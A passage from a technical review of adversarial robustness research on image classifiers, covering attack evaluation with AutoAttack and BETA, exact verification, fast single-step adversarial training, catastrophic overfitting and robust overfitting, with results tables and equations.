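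The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy over 43 networks to 54.84%. Auto-PGD with the same loss reduced it to 54.00%, and switching to the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%. One network, by Atzmon and colleagues, kept 79.67% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 41.16% against the targeted DLR attack. Its scores were so large that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero.

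On the 2017 MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD left it at 90.57%. Athalye lists a black-box attack outperforming gradient-based ones as a sign of gradient masking, so the network seems to mask its gradients somewhat. The thresholds in its first layer probably contribute. The masking is mild, however. Gowal and colleagues reduced accuracy to 88.21% using ordinary PGD with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, which is close to Square Attack's result on the leaderboard.

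AutoAttack also gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test. The limit seems tight for several adversarially trained networks. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports a later attack that lowered their CIFAR-10 figures by only 0.05 to 0.16 points. The limit can be much too high for unusual designs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by AutoAttack, lists a network built around a differential equation that kept 71.28% accuracy under the standard test. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% when the evaluators added adversarial examples made against the ordinary network it was built on.

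### Proving that no adversarial example exists

Even if a network withstands many attacks, another might succeed. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, for each image, that no allowed change can fool the network. Exact verification either proves this or finds an adversarial example.

The one-pixel network on which FGSM failed is small enough to verify by hand. Its margin is 1 − δ + 3 max(0, δ − 0.1) − 4 max(0, −δ − 0.1), and its two ReLU units switch at δ = 0.1 and δ = −0.1. The margin is linear except at these two points, so its minimum over the perturbation set is at one of them or at an edge of the set. With ε = 0.4, it is enough to check δ = −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4.

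| δ | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

All four margins are positive, which proves that no change up to 0.4 can fool the classifier on this input. With ε = 0.5, the left edge has a margin of −0.1, and the same check finds the adversarial example.

For larger networks, the usual approach hands the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input z that stays between l < 0 and u > 0 for every allowed image. Its output a = max(0, z) then satisfies four linear conditions with a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

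$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,s, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1-s)$$

If s = 1, the conditions force a = z, and if s = 0, they force a = 0. Everything else in a ReLU network is linear. For each wrong label, the solver minimises the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one. If every minimum is positive, the image is safe. The solver can discard a whole group of switch settings once it has shown that none of them can beat the best solution so far, so it doesn't have to try every setting.

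In the worst case, each unit doubles the work of exact verification, and the fully connected layer of the 2017 MNIST network alone has 1,024 units. Verification is easier when ε is small, because most units then stay either active or inactive across the whole ball and need no binary variable s.

A method that needs less computation bounds each unit separately and adds up the worst cases. For the one-pixel network at ε = 0.4, the three terms that depend on δ are at least −0.4, 0 and −1.2, so the margin is at least −0.6. This bound is correct, but it can't prove the network robust because it is negative, even though the true minimum is 0.2. The bound is loose because the three worst cases don't occur at the same δ.

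Attacks and proofs together can show how close PGD comes to the true optimum. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network so that such proofs would succeed. Croce and Hein cite a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% for this network at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between these figures, and only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided.

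A single run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left the network with 95.32% accuracy. It fooled the network on 306 images that were otherwise classified correctly. The true number of vulnerable images is between 442 and 506, so one run of a good gradient attack found between 60% and 70% of them. This share may differ for other networks, since this one was trained for verification and not against PGD.

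Nothing comparable was available for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with the measured robustness of adversarial training in that setting. The 44.00% for the 2017 CIFAR-10 network is therefore an upper limit on its robust accuracy, with no close lower limit.

### Should the attacker maximise cross-entropy?

An attack that finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy loss can still miss an input that fools the network. In Cevher's example with four labels, the input that fools the network has a loss of 0.71 and a harmless one has a loss of 1.35, so maximising the loss selects the harmless one.

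*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) bases its case against the 2017 objective on this example. Latorre and Cevher worked on both this paper and the correction to the Danskin corollary. The paper points out that the mismatch gets worse as the number of labels K grows. An input on which all labels are nearly tied has a loss close to log K, which is 2.3 for ten labels and 6.9 for a thousand. A near-tie between two labels has a loss of about 0.69 regardless of K.

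They conclude that cross-entropy "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier. This goes too far, because an image still has no adversarial example if the true maximum of its loss is below 0.693. The guarantee is lost only when the loss stays high, though this is common. The smaller CIFAR-10 network of 2017 ended training with an average loss of 1.11 on attacked images, which is too high for the guarantee to apply.

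Robey and colleagues propose that the learner and the attacker optimise different things. Minimising cross-entropy is sound for the learner, because a low loss forces a low error. The attacker should maximise the negative margin, the score of a wrong label j minus the score of the correct one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\; \max_{j \neq y}\; \big[f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

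Here f_j is the network's score for label j. If the largest negative margin is above zero, δ* fools the network; otherwise, no allowed change can. In the four-label example, the negative margin is about +0.04 for the harmful input and −0.04 for the harmless one, so this attacker correctly chooses the harmful input. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker and the learner now optimize different quantities.

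Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), handles one image like this:

1. For each wrong label j, start a separate search for the change that most raises the score of j relative to the correct label.
2. Take a number of gradient steps in each search, with a standard optimiser such as RMSprop, and project back into the perturbation set after every step.
3. Return the change that reached the largest negative margin.

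Training then takes an ordinary cross-entropy step on the attacked image. Ten labels require nine searches per image, so a ten-step attack needs about 90 forward and backward passes, compared with 10 for PGD.

Gowal and colleagues explained in 2019 why the searches should be separate. In their one-dimensional example with three labels, moving right brings the classifier closer to predicting label 1 but never makes it do so, while moving left can make it predict label 2. An attack on the largest negative margin fails from half of the starting points because it moves right. With two restarts it succeeds 75% of the time, while one search per label always succeeds. They proved that one search per label also always succeeds for any linear classifier and any convex perturbation set. Robey and colleagues extended the result about the maximiser to arbitrary networks, but did not guarantee that gradient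 steps will find it.

When used to test trained networks, BETA agrees closely with AutoAttack. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, BETA with 30 steps measured accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. The targeted version of Auto-PGD was slightly stronger than BETA with the same number of steps, so evaluators had in effect corrected the mismatch by 2020.

Training with BETA brought smaller gains than one would expect from the argument. The table gives Robey and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using the checkpoint that did best on held-out images.

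| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 43.64% | 44.36% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.62% | 41.44% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 44.54% | 44.32% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 46.91% | 45.27% |

With ten steps each, BETA and PGD training produced networks that were equally robust to Auto-PGD. BETA's clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher, but its attacks took about nine times as much computation. Increasing BETA to twenty steps raised its robustness by one point but lowered its clean accuracy below that of PGD training. BETA had a clearer advantage at the end of long training runs, when PGD-trained networks become less robust to attacks on test images.

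Other measurements suggest that the mismatch was not the main weakness of PGD on such networks. PGD with a margin loss was slightly weaker than PGD with cross-entropy on both 2017 challenge networks, leaving accuracy at 93.04% rather than 92.52% on MNIST and 47.76% rather than 47.04% on CIFAR-10. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 47.14% accuracy under attack with cross-entropy, 46.62% with the margin loss and 44.56% with an attack that switched between the two. A loss can be hard to maximize with gradient steps even when it has the right maximum. The one-pixel network has only two labels, so cross-entropy and the margin rank all inputs identically, and a small-step attack from zero misses the worst case with either.

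BETA therefore changes only the inner objective of the 2017 formulation, keeping the perturbation set, the order of moves and the gradient step at the attacked image. A drawback is that Danskin's theorem no longer applies to the update, because BETA's attacked input does not maximise the loss that the learner minimises. That input moves as the parameters change, which can affect the learner's loss to first order, and the update ignores this effect.

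## Cheaper training attacks and sudden loss of robustness (2019 to 2026)

BETA's training attack takes more computation than PGD, but most researchers who changed the attack after 2017 wanted it to take less. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that two earlier groups needed 53 and 128 graphics processors to train against PGD on ImageNet.

### Two gradients from one backward pass

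A backward pass that computes the parameter gradient ∇θL can continue one layer further, to the pixels, and give the input gradient ∇ₓL for almost no extra computation. PGD training discards half of this information, because it uses some passes only to attack and another only to update the parameters. The "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues uses every pass for both:

1. Take a batch of images x and a change δ for each one.
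2. Run one forward and one backward pass at x + δ, and keep both gradients.
3. Move θ against the parameter gradient.
4. Add ε times the sign of the input gradient to δ, and clip δ to the ball.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same batch, m times in all, then keep δ as the starting point for the next batch.

They divide the number of passes through the training set by m to keep the total computation constant. The attack is always one update out of date, because step 4 uses a gradient computed before step 3 changed the parameters.

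On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, a wide network trained in 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts was 46.33%, slightly higher than the PGD-trained network's 45.53%. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 85.96% compared with 87.25%. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.41%, so the repeated steps on each image matter. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still trains its robust models this way.

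### FGSM from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked why free training resists PGD when FGSM training, which also takes steps of size ε, does not. They suspected that the difference was the starting point, since free training begins each attack from a leftover δ and FGSM begins at the original image. They therefore drew a random point η in the ball and took one step from there:

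$$\delta = \operatorname{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\eta + \alpha \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)$$

Each update needs two forward-backward passes, one for the attack and one for the parameters. Tramèr and colleagues had also taken a random step before FGSM, but they restricted the starting point and step size more. The table gives Wong and colleagues' results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

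| Training attack | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

They concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy published for PGD training in 2017, but in their own table PGD training is 4.6 points better. The faster attack also accounts for less of the speed-up than the paper's headline claim of a robust classifier in six minutes suggests. All the runs in the table used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls once. With these techniques, PGD training took 17.5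 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, and FGSM training took 6.3. The 2017 code, which trains a much larger network, needed 4,966 minutes on the same hardware.

For small MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.3, exact verification proved that 96.8% of test images had no adversarial example within ε = 0.1 after FGSM training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. The verification problem at ε = 0.3 was too large to solve. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, FGSM training took 12 hours and reached 43.43% accuracy under PGD attack, while free training took 52 hours and reached 43.28%.

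### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from networks that had been fairly robust earlier in training and then lost their robustness almost at once. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Robustness is lost on the training images too, so the problem is not a failure to generalise to new ones. Wong and colleagues partly rescued such runs by testing the network against PGD on a small training batch and stopping when accuracy dropped, which left the two runs with 38.86% and 40.38% robust accuracy.

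Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while test accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM's single step had found inputs nearly as damaging as PGD's, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. The FGSM-trained networks of 2017 had probably lost robustness in the same way, but Mądry and colleagues reported results only from the end of training.

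Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps because it exposes the network to the whole ball instead of only its corners. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained against PGD but moved every attacked image to a corner of the ball. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so a network does not need examples from the interior.

They pointed instead to the length of the change. For a start drawn uniformly from the ball, the root-mean-square Euclidean length of the change after the step is

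$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

where d is the number of pixel values. With α = 1.25ε this is about 0.89ε√d, roughly what plain FGSM gives with a step of 7/255 in place of 8/255. With α = 2ε it is ε√d, the full length of an FGSM step, because every pixel then reaches a face of the cube wherever it started. This fits the collapse at α = 16/255. A shorter change stays closer to the image, where the linear approximation is more accurate. And plain FGSM with a step of 7/255, with no randomness at all, reached 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step (all with early stopping). The random start only postpones the problem. It raised the largest ε at which training survived from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Free training also collapsed at larger ε.

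### The gradient-alignment penalty

FGSM finds the exact maximum if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point η of the ball:

$$A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

They call A the gradient alignment. It is 1 for a loss that is linear across the ball and about 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. In the earlier one-pixel network, the slope keeps its sign only between δ = −0.1 and δ = 0.1, so at ε = 0.1 the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst case. At ε = 0.5, the two gradients point the same way for 20% of random points and opposite ways for the other 80%, so the alignment is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and FGSM steps to a harmless input.

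In their FGSM run, the alignment fell sharply when the collapse happened. They also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer, where one filter was enough to make the loss strongly non-linear near an image, so the collapse doesn't require depth or a huge number of parameters. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds λ(1 − A) to the FGSM training loss, where λ sets the term's weight. This pushes SGD to keep the loss linear enough for the single step to work. They report that GradAlign prevented the collapse and came close to ten-step PGD training, including at large ε.

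The penalty adds back some of the computation saved, because its parameter gradient requires differentiating through an input gradient, which takes a second round of backpropagation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) aligned the network's output scores instead, which halved the training time and gave better results, and then found that adding noise to the image was enough by itself. The paper attributes this effect to improved local linearity and rules out ordinary data augmentation as the cause.

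GradAlign has not proved reliable at large ε when other researchers have used it. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it three times at ε = 16/255, and all three runs collapsed. The best checkpoint had 17.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the final network had 0%. A different λ might have prevented the collapses, but searching for one would use up much of the time that a single-step attack saves.

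### The collapse batch by batch

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines how the weights move during the collapse. Pan trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights w and their exponential moving average w̄, which changes slowly because it is updated after each batch as 0.9995w̄ + 0.0005w. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs with different random seeds. The table compares the current weights at the last healthy checkpoint with those at the next one.

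| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Anyone watching clean accuracy would have thought that training had just improved. Over the same interval the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. (Pan had to recompute the batch-normalisation statistics for each checkpoint first. Without that step the effect disappears.)

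Pan then evaluated the model at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. Pan did this for twelve such lines, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and the training objective stayed within 7.5% of its level along all of them. On the six lines from after the collapse, robustness to 10-step PGD fell by 69% to 77%, mostly in the last part of the line. Robust and non-robust weights therefore lie on a nearly flat stretch of the measured loss, and because SGD follows the slope of that loss, there is little to move it back toward the robust weights.

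The 7.5% figure may understate the change because Pan trained with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct label from 1 and spreads the rest over the labels. If the setting of 0.4 means that 0.4 is spread evenly over the ten labels, the loss can't fall below about 1.44, while blind guessing gives 2.30. Most of the loss is then a constant that training can't remove, so relative changes look small. In the 2020 run, FGSM accuracy doubled at the collapse, so the measured loss there probably fell visibly. That would be worse for judging robustness, since a falling loss looks like progress.

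Pan's explanation of why the weights move at all is weaker. Pan treats the movement as random drift that the objective fails to correct, and argues informally that averaging removes such drift if it has no steady direction. But Pan also reports that in plain FGSM training, the case measured here, the drift has a steady direction and eventually shifts the average too, so something besides noise must be moving the weights.

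### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan uses the averaged weights to repair a collapsing run. After each epoch, Pan measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, Pan replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues training. At least three epochs must pass between resets, and a run can have at most five resets. The 8-point threshold lies between the largest dip in healthy runs (6.5 points) and the smallest first drop in a collapse (9.6 points).

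The reset does little for plain FGSM training because the average itself loses robustness. Plain FGSM training with the reset reached 38.34% under AutoAttack. Pan therefore applies the reset to a stronger single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and LIET is the strongest earlier single-step method in the comparison. All rows except the last come from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote.

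| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Pan's method with reset | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training. The method matches the accuracy of PGD plus weight averaging on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. However, no resets occurred in the runs on the latter two datasets, so those results measure only the underlying method.

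On CIFAR-10 the evidence for the reset comes mainly from one seed. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, to 7.57% and 7.48%, and none collapsed with it. But one of the two collapsing seeds then finished at 50.40% without triggering a reset, so the reset can't have prevented a collapse there. Pan notes that small changes to the measuring code alter which seeds collapse. The other seed recovered to 50.61% after several resets. When Pan raised the threshold to 10 points, the first reset came one epoch later and restored an average that had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without any detection, gave 49.99%. The reset can therefore work, but Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

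### Abnormal examples, triggers and curvature

Three other explanations from 2025 and 2026 differ on what goes wrong first. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), based partly on papers from 2023 and 2024, focuses on abnormal adversarial examples, which are attacked images with a lower loss than the originals. In the one-pixel network, FGSM produces one at ε = 0.5, raising the margin from 1.0 to 1.7. Training on such an image distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin shows that penalising them can prevent the collapse.

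In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) recorded the order of events in an FGSM run on CIFAR-10. Gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD around batch 3,825. The share of abnormal examples changed later than the alignment did. In Pan's finer measurements, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions also fell before robustness dropped, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Abnormal examples are therefore more likely a result of lost linearity than its cause, though they may well speed up the loss once they appear.

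On PathMNIST, a set of small images of human tissue, a network trained with the abnormal-example penalty had only 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same penalty worked on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy was 17.18%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings of the rival methods and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere.

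Their own remedy, SORA, adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the input gradient, p its sign and H the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Along p, a quadratic approximation of the loss is

$$L(x + sp) \approx L(x) + s\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\, p^{\top} H p$$

If the loss curves downwards along p, this is highest at s = −‖g‖₁ / (pᵀHp). A fixed FGSM step can overshoot that point and land where the loss is low again. SORA estimates the curvature by comparing the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, which the parameter update already computes. It then uses the resulting step size for the next batch. It caps the step at 2ε and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the computed value.

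On PathMNIST, SORA reached 35.54% under AutoAttack. Replacing the computed step with a fixed one lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random draw lowered it only to 45.35%. Teymourian and colleagues stress the variety of step sizes in their explanation. They use the term epsilon overfitting because a collapsed network can be accurate under FGSM at 6/255 and fail at 2/255. But their ablation better supports the older account, in which the step fails because the loss has curved away from its linear approximation. SORA clips attacked images only to the valid pixel range, so some training images lie outside the ε-ball and the attack no longer solves the original inner problem.

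Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule by which a particular pattern in the input, the trigger, fixes the network's answer. In their account, FGSM changes carry a weak pattern for each class, and the network learns to read the label from it. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016. Three experiments support it, all with random-start FGSM at ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10:

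- A penalty on patterns shared by the changes within a class prevented the collapse, and the final network had 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of zero.
- One epoch of training all the weights on clean images restored a collapsed network, although such networks tended to collapse again later.
- A penalty on weights far from their layer's average kept all three runs stable, at 15.70%, while an ordinary penalty on large weights did not.

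The trigger account predicts the second result, because clean images contain no FGSM pattern. The result doesn't exclude the curvature account, though, because training on clean images also stops rewarding the distortion around the FGSM point. The first result is harder to interpret. The penalty as printed compares gradient signs, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the code presumably uses something smoother. The group's measurements also show that the changes for different classes overlap almost completely after the collapse, which is odd if they carry class labels. The group replies that the pattern is only a small part of each change.

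Zhao and colleagues suggest that the outlying weights form a separate pathway for attacked images. Pan's results at ε = 8/255 indicate instead that the damage was spread over much of the network. Restoring healthy values to the layers that had changed most raised accuracy under 10-step PGD from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. The experiments do not directly contradict each other, because Pan restored whole blocks of weights, while Zhao and colleagues penalised individual ones.

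### Checking the training attack during training

The experiments best support the 2020 account, although nobody has yet shown what makes the loss stop being nearly linear. A low measured loss is evidence of robustness only while the training attack comes close to maximizing the loss, and the loss curve can't show whether it does.

A stronger attack run alongside training can detect the collapse if it is strong enough. After the collapse, Pan's network still had 86% accuracy under three-step PGD, higher than before the collapse, although ten-step PGD already broke it. The cosine between the attack's gradient and the gradient at the attacked image gives an earlier warning and needs no extra passes. Even ten-step PGD missed one of Pan's failed runs, where accuracy under ten-step PGD on the 1,000 held-out images stayed at 59.2%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD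 was still 0.85, but accuracy on the test set was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the held-out images, which is hard to explain if they were not used in training.

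## Falling training loss with worsening test robustness (2018 to 2026)

The wide CIFAR-10 network of 2017 correctly classified all of its training images under PGD attack, but only half of the test images. Researchers have since asked why this gap is much wider than in ordinary training, and why further training often widens it and eventually lowers robust accuracy on new images.

### How many examples robustness needs

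Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. Their main model has two labels, y = ±1, and a hidden vector μ with d entries of typical size 1. An example with label y is yμ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every entry. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so for large d the noise in any single entry is much larger than the signal.

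One labelled example is still enough for ordinary classification. The learner uses w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, the signal adds about d to the score because each of the d coordinates contributes a small amount, while the noise terms largely cancel. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), the error is at most 1% with high probability.

An attacker who may change each entry by ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁. After one training example, w is mostly noise with entries of typical size σ, so the attacker can remove roughly εσd. This is more than the signal once ε exceeds about 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w to σ/√n per entry, and the signal then survives if εσ/√n is below about 1. The learner therefore needs roughly ε²σ² examples, which is of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this is nearly the best possible. For values of ε up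 to 1/4 that are too large for one example to suffice, the number n of examples needed satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where c and c′ are constants.

The lower limit applies to both neural networks and linear classifiers. The best estimate of μ from the training examples is a shrunken version of their average. If no entry of this estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Given the training data, both classes are then centred at zero, so no classifier can do better than chance.

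The constants are unknown and photographs are not Gaussian, so the result can't be used to calculate a sample size for CIFAR-10. It also depends heavily on the type of data. In a second model, where every pixel is −1 or +1, linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to −1 or +1 needs only one example for any ε below 1, because rounding undoes every allowed change. The thresholds in the 2017 MNIST network work similarly. When Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer to their networks, they needed far fewer MNIST digits to reach a given robustness, but the layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

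They also trained on increasingly large subsets of SVHN, which has over 600,000 training photographs of house-number digits. Clean accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

A shortage of data can explain a wide gap, but not why robust accuracy on test images would fall during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the 2017 experiment on CIFAR-10 and tracked the test error throughout training. They trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, on images attacked with 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255. They started the learning rate (the step size of SGD) at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

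Shortly after the first learning rate cut, robust error on test images dropped to its lowest value, 43.2%. It then rose for the rest of training and ended at 51.4%, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. Error on clean test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so tracking it would not have revealed the problem.

Catastrophic overfitting has a different cause, which is that the training attack stops working. These runs used the same attack in training and testing, so the problem can be detected only by testing on images outside the training set, not by running a stronger attack on the training images.

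The table shows the robust test errors that Rice and colleagues measured under ℓ∞ attacks. The final error is the average over the last five epochs. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Dataset | ε | Lowest error | Final error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
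| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another group had released, which started with a robust error of 66.4%. Its final error also had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs.

They also found robust overfitting when perturbations were limited by Euclidean length, and in FGSM training that had avoided catastrophic overfitting. Lowering the learning rate gradually instead of in sudden cuts made the error curves smoother, but they still turned upwards, and the lowest error was higher. Wider networks had lower robust error both at their best epoch and at the end of training, but at every width they tried, error was higher at the end than at the best epoch.

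### Early stopping and the newer algorithms

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network from the epoch when it was most robust. Rice and colleagues concluded that plain PGD training with early stopping could match virtually all the gains reported over it since 2017. TRADES, a 2019 method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally saw as a substantial improvement on PGD training. That figure came from a network saved soon after the first cut in the learning rate. With the same architecture, 20-step attack and freedom to choose the best epoch, PGD training had a robust error of 42.3%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of the 2017 schedule, its error rose to 50.6%.

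These comparisons used the test set to choose the best epoch, which biases the errors downward. For an 18-layer residual network, choosing the epoch with 1,000 images held out from the training set gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch that was best on the test set, so the bias is small.

Early stopping prevents only the late decline in robustness. At its best epoch, the wide CIFAR-10 network still misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images, about three times its error rate on clean images.

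### An unstable training objective

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, looked for the cause in the shape of the adversarial loss. They used uniform stability, which compares two training runs whose datasets differ in a single example. If the two resulting networks have nearly the same expected loss on every input, no single training example matters much, so the average loss on new data must be close to the average loss on the training data.

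SGD is stable in this sense when the loss is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes little when the parameters change little. The adversarial loss may not be smooth even if the ordinary loss is. Two almost identical networks can have their worst inputs in different parts of the ball, and their parameter gradients may then differ considerably. If h is the adversarial loss on one example,

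$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1) - \nabla h(\theta_2)\| \le L_\theta \|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2L_z\varepsilon$$

where L_θ and L_z limit how fast the parameter gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the parameters and with the input. The last term remains however close the two networks are. A step with learning rate η can therefore push the two runs apart by up to 2ηL_zε, even when both runs use the same example.

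For a loss that is convex in the parameters, Xiao and colleagues add up these effects over T steps. The expected amount by which the adversarial loss on new data exceeds the lowest achievable value is at most

$$\Big(2LL_z\varepsilon + \frac{2L^2}{n}\Big)\eta T \;+\; \frac{D^2}{\eta T} \;+\; L^2\eta$$

Here L limits the length of the parameter gradient, n is the number of training examples and D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. The first term covers the gap between training data and new data, and it grows with T. The second term falls with T because longer training fits the training data better. The sum is smallest at

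$$T^* = \frac{D}{\eta\sqrt{2LL_z\varepsilon + 2L^2/n}}$$

For example, with L = 1, D = 10, η = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the best stopping time is about 158,000 steps without an attacker and about 10,000 steps if 2L_zε is 0.01.

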